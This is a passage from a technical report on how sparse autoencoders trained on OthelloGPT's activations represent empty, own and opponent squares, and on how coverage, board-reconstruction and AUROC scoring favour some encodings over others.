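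The same control gives some evidence about the squares. In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in embedding space were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random encoding. Neighbouring squares may therefore share directions in the real activations. If so, the assumption that their contributions are perpendicular is only roughly true.

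Probes also learn directions for reading a value, which can differ from the directions in which the network writes it. Suppose that two squares contribute along directions 53° apart. To read the first square without interference from the second, a probe needs a direction perpendicular to the second contribution, which is 37° away from the first. The lengths of probe directions can mislead too, because a smaller contribution needs a larger weight to change the score by the same amount. If colour affected the activations much less than occupancy did, the probe could still have larger weights for colour.

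Probe accuracy is therefore the same for every basis of the plane, but L0 doubles if an autoencoder uses separate latents for occupancy and colour instead of one latent per disc.

Some changes of basis leave the L1 penalty unchanged. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on two versions of Othello with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. The best rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. A single rotation, applied to the activations at any layer but the last, also let the network continue a game from one version with the correct moves for the other. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so an autoencoder's L1 penalty would be nearly the same for both versions. This suggests that the shape of the triangle is a reproducible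 result of training, but the experiment does not measure that shape.

### Measuring the triangle

Checking the geometric-median condition for the L1 reference value requires each square's average activations for empty, mine and theirs, and the distances and angles between these averages. Singh and colleagues' result suggests which plane to look in, but none of these probe studies reports the averages.

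Cao and colleagues come closest to reporting a distance. They compared moves that flip exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same position that left that disc alone. The probe's score for "mine" minus "theirs" on that disc differed by 13.98 between the two cases (95% interval 13.86 to 14.10), which shows that the network clearly updates the colour. But this difference is in units of the probe's scores, and doubling the probe's weights would double it without changing the activations.

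Averaging the activations for each square value would also give a misleading triangle, because a square is more often empty early in the game. If the 60 playable squares filled in random order, the average move number would be 20.3 when a square is empty and 39.7 when it is occupied. The boards averaged for an occupied square would therefore have about 18 more discs elsewhere, on average, in addition to the disc on the square itself.

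This would distort the angle considerably. If every square has perpendicular occupancy and colour axes of length 1, the true angle at "empty" is 90°. The other discs then add a vector of length 2.4 to the averages for both "mine" and "theirs", which shrinks the apparent angle to 42°. "Empty" would seem to become the L1 reference at a frequency of 48.3% instead of 41.4%.

A regression on the whole board would largely avoid this. One would fit

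$$x\approx b+\sum_s\left(M_s\,a_s+T_s\,c_s\right),$$

where $M_s$ and $T_s$ are 1 when square $s$ is "mine" or "theirs" and 0 otherwise. The vector $a_s$ is then the effect of changing the square from empty to "mine" while the other squares stay the same, and $c_s$ is the corresponding effect for "theirs". Their lengths are two sides of the triangle, $\lVert a_s-c_s\rVert$ is the third, and the angle at "empty" follows from

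$$\cos\theta_s=\frac{a_s\cdot c_s}{\lVert a_s\rVert\,\lVert c_s\rVert}.$$

The regression should include whose turn it is as a separate variable. It cannot also separate out a linear effect of the move number, because the number of discs is always the move number plus four. If OthelloGPT has a direction for how far the game has progressed, the fit would add an equal share of that direction to every playable square's contribution.

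The first move of each game also needs separate treatment. Cao and colleagues found that its activation vector has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position, and they excluded it when measuring how activations change during a game. A typical playable square is empty at about 30 of the 59 positions, so including the first position could shift the average activation for "empty" by a distance of about 10.

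The angle should be measured for each square separately, because squares can have different triangles even though a tensor product probe uses the same three vectors $f_c$ for the whole board. With 64 dimensions for the squares, the probe can give each square its own pair of directions, and Lee and colleagues show that it is then equivalent to 64 ordinary probes.

The four centre squares have no triangle because they can never be empty. Lee and colleagues give the same reason for these squares being outliers in their plots. A probe's training data contains no examples of "empty" there, so its "empty" row only has to keep that score low, and only the difference between "mine" and "theirs" matters. The regression likewise needs only one indicator for each centre square, and it can measure only the distance between the two colours there.

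## Which square values autoencoders trained on OthelloGPT isolate

Researchers have trained many autoencoders on OthelloGPT and checked which square values get their own latents, but nobody has measured the triangle formed by a square's three values. The calculations from firing frequency predict "empty" latents on squares that fill early and only "mine" and "theirs" latents on squares that fill late. The pattern in the trained autoencoders is also uneven across squares and partly agrees with this prediction.

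### "Empty" near the centre, colour in the corners

In early 2024, a researcher trained a new OthelloGPT on 640,000 random games, then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the model's layer 6 activations. The autoencoder had an L1 penalty and no decoder bias, and it used the same weights for encoding and decoding. About 122 latents were active per position on average, and the reconstructions did not capture 17% of the variance in the activations.

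AUROC measured how well a latent isolated a square value. It is the probability that the latent is more active at a random position where the square has that value than at a random position where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect latent gives 1. Linear probes scored above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and value, and the other 12 were all for the four centre squares. Only nine of the 180 had a latent that scored above 0.9, and all nine were for "empty". The best latent for a colour scored 0.86, on a corner, and the best away from the corners scored 0.83.

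Ten runs with different random seeds gave a similar map. Most of the successful latents were for "empty" on squares near the centre, and corners were the only squares where a latent ever scored above 0.9 for a colour. Later runs used separate encoder and decoder weights and tried earlier layers, which raised the total from nine to 33. In one run at layer 3, about 30 latents passed, and all but one were for squares in the ring around the centre or on the edge of the board. The map of that run shows how many values were found on each square, but not which ones.

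The researcher accepted 122 active latents because one indicator per square would take up 64, leaving the rest for other properties. The count of 64 applies to an encoding without a reference value. With "empty" as the reference, the average position needs only 34 active latents, one per disc, or 35 if an always-on latent has to replace the missing decoder bias. The autoencoder had more than three active latents per disc, so a shortage of active latents can't explain why so few squares had their own latent.

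The table compares these results with the L1 predictions for a board that fills ring by ring.

| Squares | Predicted latents | Latents with AUROC above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | One or both colours | None |
| Ring around the centre | Empty, mine and theirs | Empty |
| Next ring | Mine and theirs, perhaps a weak "empty" | Almost none |
| Edge without corners | Mine and theirs | Few at layer 6, more at layer 3 |
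| Corners | Mine and theirs | A colour, in some runs |

The prediction is right about where "empty" latents appear and about colour latents in the corners, but wrong about the colours near the centre and nearly everything in the next ring.

The predictions assume a decoder bias, which the first autoencoder lacked, but this makes less difference than one might expect because an always-on latent can act like a bias. Suppose such a latent adds the "empty" contributions of many squares, and that all contributions are perpendicular and equally long. By the same L1 calculation as before, adding a square to this latent lowers the L1 penalty only if the square is empty more than about a third of the time. So only squares that fill early would keep their own "empty" latents.

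### What the AUROC threshold misses

The AUROC count treats latents for "empty" and "occupied" very differently. An "occupied" latent scores 0 for "empty", because it is off whenever the square is empty. For "mine", it correctly ranks a disc of the player to move above an empty square, but ties when the comparison is with an opponent's disc. If the square is empty in a fraction $p$ of positions, the two colours are equally common and a tie counts as half, its score for either colour is

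$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{0.5+1.5\,p}{1+p}.$$

This formula is derived here, not taken from any of the studies. For a square that is empty half of the time, it gives 0.83, the same as the best score for a colour on a non-corner square. The latent with that score may therefore have contained no information about colour.

A latent that only detects whether a square is occupied scores above 0.9 when the square is empty more than two thirds of the time. This is plausible for corners because they fill late. Such a latent would then count as a success for both "mine" and "theirs", so the corner results are weak evidence that the autoencoder separated the two colours.

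Latents that respond only to whether a square is occupied could produce much of the observed map. If each one fired for the rarer state, squares near the centre would have "empty" latents, which the count includes. Edge squares would have "occupied" latents, and the count would include many of them twice, once for each colour. In the ring between, squares are empty about 36% to 50% of the time in the two hypothetical filling orders. An "occupied" latent there would score only 0.77 to 0.83 for a colour, which is too low to count, so the threshold could explain part of the gap in that ring.

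### Frequency or ease of computation

The researcher suggested that the autoencoder had found the values that are easiest to compute. To determine whether a square is empty, the network only has to check whether its token has appeared in the game so far. A corner disc can never flip, so its owner depends only on who placed it and whose turn it is. For any other disc, the network has to track every flip. The autoencoder is trained only on the activations, but values that are harder to compute may be represented more weakly or noisily there, and an L1 penalty removes weak contributions first.

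This explanation is especially plausible for a poorly trained network. The new OthelloGPT made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and its linear probes were wrong on 10% of squares. But another team trained autoencoders of several sizes on the original network, also at layer 6, and got very similar results, so the new network's weakness is unlikely to be the main cause.

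Firing frequency explains many of the same observations. Near the centre, "empty" is rare and easy to compute, while in a corner each colour is rare and the corner's owner is easy to compute. The autoencoders' successes therefore don't show whether rarity or ease of computation mattered.

The autoencoders almost never had an "empty" latent that passed the threshold for squares in the next ring, although whether a square is empty is just as easy to compute there as in the ring around the centre. Ease of computation alone therefore does not explain the difference, but frequency could. Squares in the next ring fill later and are empty more often, so an "empty" latent would be active more often and incur a larger sparsity penalty.

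But frequency does not explain why that ring also had no colour latents. If the board filled ring by ring, the survival threshold for $\lambda$ derived earlier would be $1.81a$ for "empty" in the ring around the centre, $1.77a$ for a colour on the edge and $1.36a$ for a colour in the ring between them. A penalty between $1.36a$ and $1.77a$ would produce the gap, but it would also shrink the surviving latents so much that each left more than half of its square's variance unexplained. The autoencoder left only 17% of the total variance unexplained, so the penalty was probably much weaker. Most of the information about the missing squares must then have been in other latents, unless the squares account for only a small part of the variance.

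### Latents for several squares

One reader of the experiment argued that nobody should have expected latents for single squares, because an L1 penalty favours latents for combinations of properties. Even if the network has a direction for property A, the autoencoder may learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A without B". If this is right, a few latents together should identify a square's value even where no single latent does, which can be tested.

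The earlier calculation for two squares supports the first part of this argument. Merging saves about 8% of the L1 penalty if the squares are independent and 23% if they agree 80% of the time. The savings are therefore largest when the data contain strong regularities, such as the long runs of one colour that another reader pointed to.

Every legal move in Othello creates such a run, because the new disc, the discs it flips and the disc at the other end form a line of at least three discs of the same colour. One latent in the first autoencoder fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. If these squares always had the same value, the single latent's activation would be $2.24a$ by the earlier formula for larger groups, compared with a total of $5a$ for five separate latents.

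The same latent fired more weakly when the five squares in the next column, E2 to E6, were all white. This looks like a partial match, and it may come from OthelloGPT's geometry. Lee and colleagues found that their probe learned similar vectors for neighbouring squares, so a latent for one column would also respond somewhat to the column beside it.

If runs in the data are the main cause, changing the training method should make little difference, but changing the games could make a large difference. A follow-up later in 2024 tested the first prediction. It used the same OthelloGPT at layer 3 and the same threshold, and its autoencoders had separate encoder and decoder weights with a bias in both. The table shows the best result for several sparsity rules.

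| Sparsity rule | Square values with AUROC above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 29 |
| Smooth approximation to counting active latents | 38 |
| TopK with $k=85$ | 34 |
| TopK with $k=70$, keeping a small remainder of the other activations | 45 |

Without a sparsity rule, only one latent passed, so sparsity pressure helps isolate single squares, even if it also encourages merging. The differences between the rules are harder to interpret because the search tried only a few settings for each rule and dropped weaker candidates before counting their latents.

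TopK did at least as well as L1, although merging saves a larger share of TopK slots than of the L1 penalty. This may be because $k$ was 70 or 85, which is always enough for one latent per disc without merging squares. A smaller $k$ would better test whether TopK encourages merging.

### Earlier and later layers

The choice of layer could also explain the low count at layer 6. OthelloGPT has to predict legal moves, so its last layers may need to represent only which moves are legal. The contents of individual squares would then matter less and make smaller contributions. A researcher who trained autoencoders with 512 to 1,024 latents on the original network reported that latents for "empty", "mine" and "theirs" were rare in later layers but more common in the middle ones. The later latents more often stood for a combination of a few nearby squares. The interventions by Hazineh and colleagues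 fit this explanation, since they worked mostly in the middle layers even though probes stayed accurate in later ones.

Move legality is also hard to distinguish from "empty", because every legal move is on an empty square. In the first autoencoder, several latents that seemed to indicate a legal move fired when the square was empty, whether or not the move was legal. They scored well for legality only because many empty squares were legal moves. A count of "legal move" latents would therefore include some that represent the square value "empty".

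### Single latents and whole boards

Karvonen and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, training more than 500 autoencoders on the original OthelloGPT with 300 million tokens each. They used standard and gated autoencoders, each with either an ordinary L1 penalty or one whose exponent falls during training. They scored how well each autoencoder captured which squares held discs of each colour.

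Besides coverage, which looks at the best single latent for each property, they used board reconstruction, which measures how well the latents identify the discs together. The best scores were:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoders on OthelloGPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The coverage score understates how well single latents did. Cao and colleagues, who use the same scoring suite, point out that masking "empty" limits the score to 0.667 in Othello. They leave their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the earlier ones. If the limit also applies to the 0.52, the average for the two colours is about 0.78, which is still well below the probes.

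Few latents match one colour on one square exactly, but together they recover almost the whole board. Only latents that indicate a particular colour with at least 95% precision count towards this reconstruction score, so latents that only show a square is occupied can't account for it. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the same gap between individual matches and reconstruction in chess to the many latents that represent a configuration of several squares, since each of these latents reliably identifies the pieces in its configuration.

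The near-zero reconstruction score for the random network shows that the latents depend on what OthelloGPT learned. An autoencoder could in principle pick up patterns in the list of moves even from an untrained network, but those patterns would not have been enough to recover the colours.

Merging is probably only part of the explanation, however. Autoencoders with 8,192 latents did better than those with 4,096 on both scores. If the extra latents had represented only combinations, coverage should have stayed the same or fallen. Lowering the exponent of the penalty also improved coverage over ordinary L1, even though a lower exponent gives more incentive to replace several active latents with one. But a lower exponent also reduces shrinkage, which could have outweighed the incentive to merge.

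Neither score includes empty squares, so the results from the largest set of autoencoders trained on OthelloGPT show that colours can be recovered from the latents, but not whether "empty" became the reference value or had its own latents.

### More active latents than the board needs

Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder, also on activations after the sixth layer. They took five from those that Karvonen and colleagues had released: the four designs above and a TopK autoencoder. They trained the other three themselves, using BatchTopK, SpaDE and a variant of SpaDE based on cosine similarity. SpaDE activates latents according to how close the activation vector is to a set of learned prototypes.

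With their default settings, the eight types of autoencoder had between 32.5 and 1,808 active latents on average (their L0), so a direct comparison would have mixed the effects of design with those of sparsity. Cao and colleagues first found the version of each type with the best average score across coverage, board reconstruction, the share of variance explained and how well OthelloGPT still predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. These eight versions had a mean L0 of 219. They then selected the version of each type with an L0 closest to 219, which gave values from 184 to 260.

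An L0 of 219 is far above what any of the earlier encodings needs. On average, 34 latents are active with "empty" as the reference, and 68 with separate latents for occupancy and colour. Even if an autoencoder used the second encoding, about 150 of its active latents would have to represent something else.

Some of these latents may represent legal moves or recent moves, which the network also has to track. Others may represent overlapping combinations, so several fire for the same disc. The selection method also favours a high L0, because having more active latents generally makes the activations easier to reconstruct. So 219 is not an estimate of how many latents the board requires.

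At an L0 as high as 219, the reference value has little effect on a TopK budget. Replacing the one-hot encoding with one that uses "empty" as the reference saves 30 active latents on average, or about 14%. The choice still matters under L1, because each additional activation increases the penalty regardless of how many other latents are active.

Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight autoencoders, although their L0 values were similar, so the number of active latents is a poor indicator of whether they identify the discs. The differences in reconstruction may not be due to design alone, because the three new autoencoders were trained on rescaled activations and the five older ones were not.

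### Latents for occupied corners

Other work reports latents for particular squares, some with a clear polarity. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with ten random seeds on every layer of their own OthelloGPT. For each seed, they took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for some square value and counted how often each square appeared. In layer 1, most of the latents were for corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, squares near the centre became more prominent, and the edges stayed prominent.

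Du and colleagues take this to mean that the network learns the shape of the board first and then the changing discs in the middle. But their maps combine "empty", "mine" and "theirs", and their threshold is low. By the formula above, an "occupied" latent scores at least 0.7 for both colours on any square that is empty more than a quarter of the time. The maps therefore show where latents contain information about the board, but not whether those latents distinguish the colours.

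Du and colleagues' test for stable discs is more revealing, although they designed it for another purpose. A disc is stable if neither player can flip it for the rest of the game. The researchers labelled the stable discs in 104,000 positions and looked for latents that predicted the labels. In layer 2, one latent scored 0.950 for the bottom-left corner and another scored 0.948 for the top-right corner.

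Corner discs are always stable, so a corner is "stable" whenever it is "occupied". A latent that fired for only one colour would miss about half of the occupied positions and score about 0.75. The two latents must therefore respond to discs of both colours, which makes them "occupied" latents. The frequency calculation predicts this polarity for a yes/no variable on a square that fills late.

It is less clear why these corners had an "occupied" latent, because the L1 calculation favours separate latents for "mine" and "theirs" once the network represents colour. The reason may be that the layer is early, where linear probes can already distinguish the colours but less accurately than in later layers. If colour had only a small effect on the activations there, using one latent for both colours would add little reconstruction error.

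The latent for the top-right corner also scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for five squares below it on the same edge. It could score well on those squares while tracking only the corner, because Du and colleagues count an edge disc as stable only if it is next to another stable disc, so a stable edge usually starts from an occupied corner. Du and colleagues warn that the supposed stability latents may combine simpler properties of corners and edges. The results also varied between two seeds.

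### Latents for unplayed squares

Near the centre, some latents have the opposite polarity. Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer network on random games on a 6×6 board for *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, and trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the residual stream after each layer. The autoencoders use JumpReLU with a separate threshold for each latent, and a penalty on the number of active latents. Training rewards them for preserving the network's next-move predictions and does not require them to reconstruct the activations accurately.

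To find out what a latent represents, Zhang fitted a decision tree that predicts when it fires from about 700 yes/no properties of the game. Four autoencoder latents that the thesis describes in detail had almost perfectly accurate rules:

| After layer | The latent fires as long as |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has played square 8 |
| 2 | Nobody has played square 16 or 17 |
| 3 | Nobody has played square 16 |
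| 4 | Nobody has played square 27 |

These are "empty" latents. Zhang describes them as tracking the sequence of moves, but a playable square is empty until someone plays there. The second latent is on only when two particular squares are both empty.

Squares 8, 16 and 27 lie in the ring around the centre, where the frequency calculation favours "empty" latents. Two of them are possible opening moves. Square 17 is on the edge, but its latent also requires square 16 to be empty. The agreement is suggestive, but these are chosen examples rather than a count of all latents. They are also easy to compute, since each depends only on whether a token has appeared, and that would favour them too.

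The thesis also describes a "theirs" latent for square 8. It comes from a transcoder, a related network that predicts the output of part of a layer instead of reconstructing the residual stream. The decision tree for this latent could have used absolute colour, but its best rule was that the square held an opponent's disc. The probe results also favour player-relative colour.

The autoencoders had between 22.9 and 45.4 active latents after each of the first five layers and 256.1 after the last. The average position on a 6×6 board has about 20 discs, so encoding it takes about 20 active latents with "empty" as the reference, 36 with one-hot indicators and about 40 with separate latents for occupancy and colour. The counts after the fourth and fifth layers, 24.0 and 22.9, look close to one latent per disc.

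That match may be a coincidence. Simple rules almost perfectly predicted only 15.4% and 10.2% of the analysed latents in those two layers, so most did not simply represent one square. The autoencoders also needed to keep only information that affected the predicted moves. Zhang reports that simple positions activated about 15 latents and complex middle-game positions about 40. If each disc activated one latent, the number should keep rising until the end of the game.

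The same variation led Zhang to reject TopK. In early experiments, fixing the number of active latents made the latents much harder to interpret, because simple positions at the start and easy ones near the end had to use as many as complex positions. The earlier calculation also predicts more active latents than needed at the start, but too few at the end. This mismatch at the end suggests that the difficulty of predicting the next move affected these autoencoders more than the number of discs did.

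The large L0 after the final layer supports the idea that late activations mainly represent the network's output. The share of autoencoder latents with an almost perfect rule also fell steadily, from 35.8% after the first layer to 6.8% after the last. The trees could use only the properties Zhang included, so some of the decline may be due to missing properties rather than to latents lacking a simple meaning.

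### Recovery by value and frequency

None of these studies plots how well autoencoders recover "empty", "mine" and "theirs" against how often each value occurs on each square. The 2024 count comes closest because it lists the values that passed at layer 6, but it gives no frequencies and misses "occupied" latents. Karvonen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues average their scores over squares and leave out "empty", while Du and colleagues combine all three values in their maps.

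Such a plot could be made with the autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues have released. It would require finding the best latent for each value of each square, including "occupied", and comparing its score with that value's frequency in replayed games. The decoder bias would show which value, if any, serves as the reference on each square.

Even this plot would not fully separate frequency from ease of computation, because both depend on a square's location. A better test would keep OthelloGPT the same and change only the positions used to train the autoencoder. Most squares are usually empty early in the game and occupied late in it. If frequency determines which latents form, an autoencoder trained only on late positions should have many more "empty" latents on outer squares than one trained only on early positions. If ease of computation matters instead, the difference should be small,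 since the network computes each square's value in the same way for both.

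## How the scoring rule favours an encoding

The best autoencoders trained on OthelloGPT scored 0.52 on coverage and 0.95 on board reconstruction. Both measures start from a list of properties to look for, so, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, they are sensitive to the researcher's preconceptions. For an Othello board, the list and the scoring formula also favour some encodings over others that carry the same information.

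### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both measures turn each latent into a yes/no classifier. A latent counts as on if its activation exceeds a chosen fraction $t$ of the largest activation it reaches in the data. Its precision $P$ for a property is the share of its "on" positions where the property holds, and its recall $R$ is the share of positions with the property where it is on. The F1 score combines the two:

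$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Coverage is the highest F1 score that any latent achieves for each property, averaged over a list of properties. For Othello, the list has 128 properties, one for each colour on each square.

Board reconstruction combines predictions from multiple latents. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find every property that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its latents is on. They then compute F1 for each predicted board and average over boards.

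A small example constructed for this report shows how much the measures can differ. It has two squares, each of which is empty, mine or theirs, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The table lists scores for several sets of latents, with F1 for board reconstruction pooled over the nine boards.

| Latents | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mine and theirs for each square | 1.00 | 1.00 |
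| One for each combination except two empty squares | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Empty and mine for each square | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Occupied for each square | 0.67 | 0 |
| One latent that is always on | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, "mine" on the first square holds in three of the nine combinations, and each matching latent is active in only one of them. Such a latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The latents together still identify every disc. With three squares and 26 such latents, coverage falls to 0.2 while board reconstruction stays at 1. A latent that is always on would still have a coverage of 0.5, although it carries no information about the board.

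The third row also describes every board completely, because a square with both latents off must be "theirs". But neither measure gives credit for a value that the autoencoder represents by keeping its latents off.

Published versions of the measures set the threshold $t$ differently. The formula in Karvonen and colleagues' paper sets it separately for each property, but their text describes trying ten thresholds and keeping the best overall coverage. Cao and colleagues use one threshold for all properties, while *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), which applies coverage to chess, sets one for each property.

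The choice of threshold matters for a latent that fires at strength 1 for "empty" and 2 for "mine", as happens when the bias is at "theirs" on a straight colour axis. At a threshold of 0.5, the latent identifies "mine" perfectly. At 0.2 or less, where Karvonen and colleagues usually found the best coverage, it also counts as on for empty squares, so its F1 for "mine" falls to about 0.53 on an average square.

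Cao and colleagues also pool all squares and positions before computing F1 for board reconstruction, so boards with more discs count for more. The last 20 of the 59 positions in a game contain 53% of the discs. An autoencoder that does badly late in the game, for example because TopK allows too few active features, would therefore tend to lose more F1 under their version than under the original.

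In either version, the precision requirement applies to each latent separately, so the combined predictions can be much less precise. Suppose ten latents for the same property each fire at 100 positions. All ten are correct at the same 95 positions, but each is wrong at five positions where no other latent fires. Each latent has a precision of 95%, but together they are right at 95 positions and wrong at 50, a precision of only 66%. This problem affects autoencoders with many overlapping latents the most.

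### How frequency changes F1

A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This gives a score of 0.43 for a colour that occurs in 27% of positions and 0.64 for "empty", which occurs in 47%, although the latent is useless for both. Informative latents also score higher for common properties, as the table shows for a latent that is on at 90% of the positions with the property and 10% of those without it.

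| Property | Frequency | F1 if always on | F1 with 90% hits and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour on an edge square, if rings fill in order | 11% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| One colour on an average square | 27% | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Empty, on an average square | 47% | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Occupied, on an average square | 53% | 0.69 | 0.91 |

A coverage score of 0.67 can therefore mean different things on different squares. An "occupied" latent also scores 0.67 for either colour if the two colours are equally common on that square. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is 0.5, however often the square is occupied.

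F1 also depends on whether a latent detects the "yes" or the "no" of a yes/no property. An edge square that is empty 77% of the time is occupied 23% of the time. With the same 10% error rates, a latent for "empty" would score 0.93 and one for "occupied" would score 0.80. L1 and TopK favour latents for the rarer answer, so F1 gives a lower score to the latent that training encourages, even when both are equally accurate.

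Whether a latent meets the precision requirement in board reconstruction also depends on how often the property holds. Suppose a latent is on whenever a property holds and at 2% of other positions. Its precision is about 98% if the property holds 45% of the time, but 87% if it holds 11% of the time. Latents with the same error rates would therefore count towards reconstruction near the centre but not at the edge.

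### What happens to "empty"

Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders gain no credit on either measure for identifying empty squares. If no high-precision latent is on, the predicted board has no discs, which treats every square as empty. The scoring rule therefore makes "empty" the reference value, whatever the decoder bias represents.

In the two-square example, this rule gives the set with "mine" and "theirs" a higher score than the set with "empty" and "mine". If the list included all three values, both sets would have a coverage of 0.78. Each set has a perfect latent for two of the values, and its best F1 for the third is 1/3, from a latent for the other square.

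Leaving out values that are easy to guess can be reasonable. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues also leave out pieces on their starting squares, because an autoencoder can infer many of them from how far the game has progressed. An autoencoder trained on activations after the chess network's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 under this rule and 0.52 without it. Early in an Othello game, "empty" is similarly easy to guess from the move number. But leaving out "empty" also hides whether an autoencoder represents it with a latent, with the bias or not at all.

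### Whether the cap applies to the published 0.52

Leaving out "empty" may also have lowered the coverage scores. The scoring suite still divides by 192 properties, although only 128 can add to the score, which produces the cap of 0.667 that Cao and colleagues report.

Two details in the published paper appear to count against this. Its formula divides by the number of properties in the list, which it gives as 128, and its linear probes have a coverage of 0.99 in Othello, far above the cap. However, the probes' coverage and reconstruction scores are identical in each game, at 0.98 in chess and 0.99 in Othello, and the appendix gives only one F1 score per property for the chess probes. Karvonen and colleagues may therefore have scored the probes separately and entered the result in both columns, in which case the 0.99 isn't evidence of which divisor they used for autoencoders.

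However, the rescored autoencoders give some evidence that the original 0.52 did not come from dividing by 128. If it had, dividing by 192 should have lowered it to about 0.35. Cao and colleagues' uncorrected coverage scores reach about 0.5, and their collection includes autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues released. This is not conclusive, because the collection also includes new autoencoders and the two teams may have scored different positions.

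The score for a network with random weights provides another check, which neither team discusses. A latent that is always on carries no information, but its F1, averaged over all squares and both colours, is about 0.42 if squares fill in random order and 0.40 if they fill ring by ring. The best autoencoder trained on the random network had a coverage of only 0.27. That is worse than the always-on latent if the divisor was 128, but almost exactly what that latent would score (0.27 to 0.28) if the divisor was 192.

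This check depends on at least one of the autoencoders having a latent that was on nearly all the time. That is likely, because the training penalties ranged from 0.02 to 2.0 and the weakest do little to discourage such latents. A latent that fired only in the second half of the game would score even higher than one that is always on, since most squares are occupied by then.

The cap therefore probably applies to the published 0.52, which would make the average F1 for the two colours about 0.78. If it did not apply, the best autoencoder would have done worse than a set of 64 "occupied" latents, which would score 0.67 without distinguishing the colours.

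Rescoring the original files with both divisors would settle the question. adamkarvonen's *othello_saes*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists separate files for the autoencoders trained on OthelloGPT and on the random network.

### Scoring only before White's move

Karvonen and colleagues took activations only before White's move, so a latent has the same score under player-relative and absolute labels. Their main text can therefore describe the Othello properties as black and white while their appendix describes them as mine and yours.

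Read literally, the restriction applies to training as well as scoring. But it is not in the paper's list of training settings, and the appendix describes it only for chess, as a rule about where to measure the board. It is therefore unclear which positions the Othello autoencoders were trained on.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their interpretable latents usually track properties relative to the player to move. In one of their chess examples, a latent fires for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. They suggest it may represent an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. They give no comparable example for Othello.

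The released Othello autoencoders could be used to test whether a latent represents "mine" or "white". At positions before Black's move, a latent for "mine" should fire for black discs, while a latent for "white" should fire for white discs. The test would work even if the autoencoders were trained only on positions before White's move, because the encoder can be applied to any activation vector. It would show how the learned directions behave on the other player's turn, but finding out which labelling an autoencoder tends to learn would require training on both turns.

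### AUROC and rectified directions

AUROC avoids some of F1's problems. It compares a position that has a property with one that does not, so it needs no threshold and does not depend on how often the property occurs. A latent that is always on at the same strength scores 0.5 for every property, because every comparison is a tie. The latent with 90% hits and 10% false alarms scores 0.90 in every row of the frequency table.

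Reversing both the property and the score also leaves AUROC unchanged, because the same pairs of positions remain correctly ordered. Reversing only the property changes an AUROC of $A$ to $1-A$, so taking the larger of the two gives an "occupied" latent the same result for "empty" as for "occupied".

With three square values, however, AUROC depends partly on frequency, because the positions without "mine" are a mixture of "empty" and "theirs" that varies from square to square. By the formula derived earlier, an "occupied" latent scores 0.59 for "mine" on a square that is empty 9% of the time and 0.94 on one that is empty 77% of the time. Comparing two values at a time removes this dependence. The same latent then scores 1 for "mine" against "empty" and 0.5 for "mine" against "theirs" on every square.

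A latent can also have a high AUROC and still give many false alarms when a value is rare. For a value that occurs 11% of the time, the value is present in only 54% of the positions where the latent with an AUROC of 0.90 is on.

The early 2024 experiment that found nine single-square latents also used AUROC to score linear probes. Since only the differences between a probe's three scores for a square, $\ell_E$, $\ell_M$ and $\ell_T$, affect its predictions, the researcher used "rectified" directions. For "mine", the rectified score is

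$$\ell_M-\tfrac12(\ell_E+\ell_T),$$

and the formulas for the other two values follow the same pattern. Anything added to all three scores cancels out.

These scores are also some evidence about the geometry of the three values, which the write-up of the experiment does not discuss. The rectified scores for "empty" exceeded 0.9 on all 60 playable squares. If "empty" lay halfway between "mine" and "theirs" in activation space, no weighted sum of the activations could rank it above both, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. So the three values must form a triangle in that network too, though its angles cannot be determined from the scores.

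The scoring method may be partly responsible for the probes' low scores on the centre squares. These squares are never empty, so AUROC for "empty" has no positive cases, and the $\ell_E$ term in the rectified scores for "mine" and "theirs" carries no useful information. The plain difference $\ell_M-\ell_T$ would test colour better there.

### A report that does not depend on the encoding

A fairer report would separate the question of whether the autoencoder preserves what a square holds from the question of whether single latents isolate it. Coverage and board reconstruction mix the two.

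One can answer the first question by training a linear probe on OthelloGPT's original activations and applying it to the autoencoder's reconstructions. This tests whether the reconstruction preserves the plane in which Singh and colleagues located each square's three values. Reversing a latent and moving the bias to match does not change the reconstruction, so it cannot change the score.

The probe's accuracy should be calculated separately for each value and then averaged, so that guessing the most common value does not help. Uninformative reconstructions would then score 33% on playable squares, which have three possible values, and 50% on the centre squares, which have only two.

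This accuracy alone is not enough, because an autoencoder with no sparsity at all could reconstruct every square perfectly. The report therefore also needs the best single latent for each pair of values, scored by AUROC and counted in either direction. For the two-square example, the results would be:

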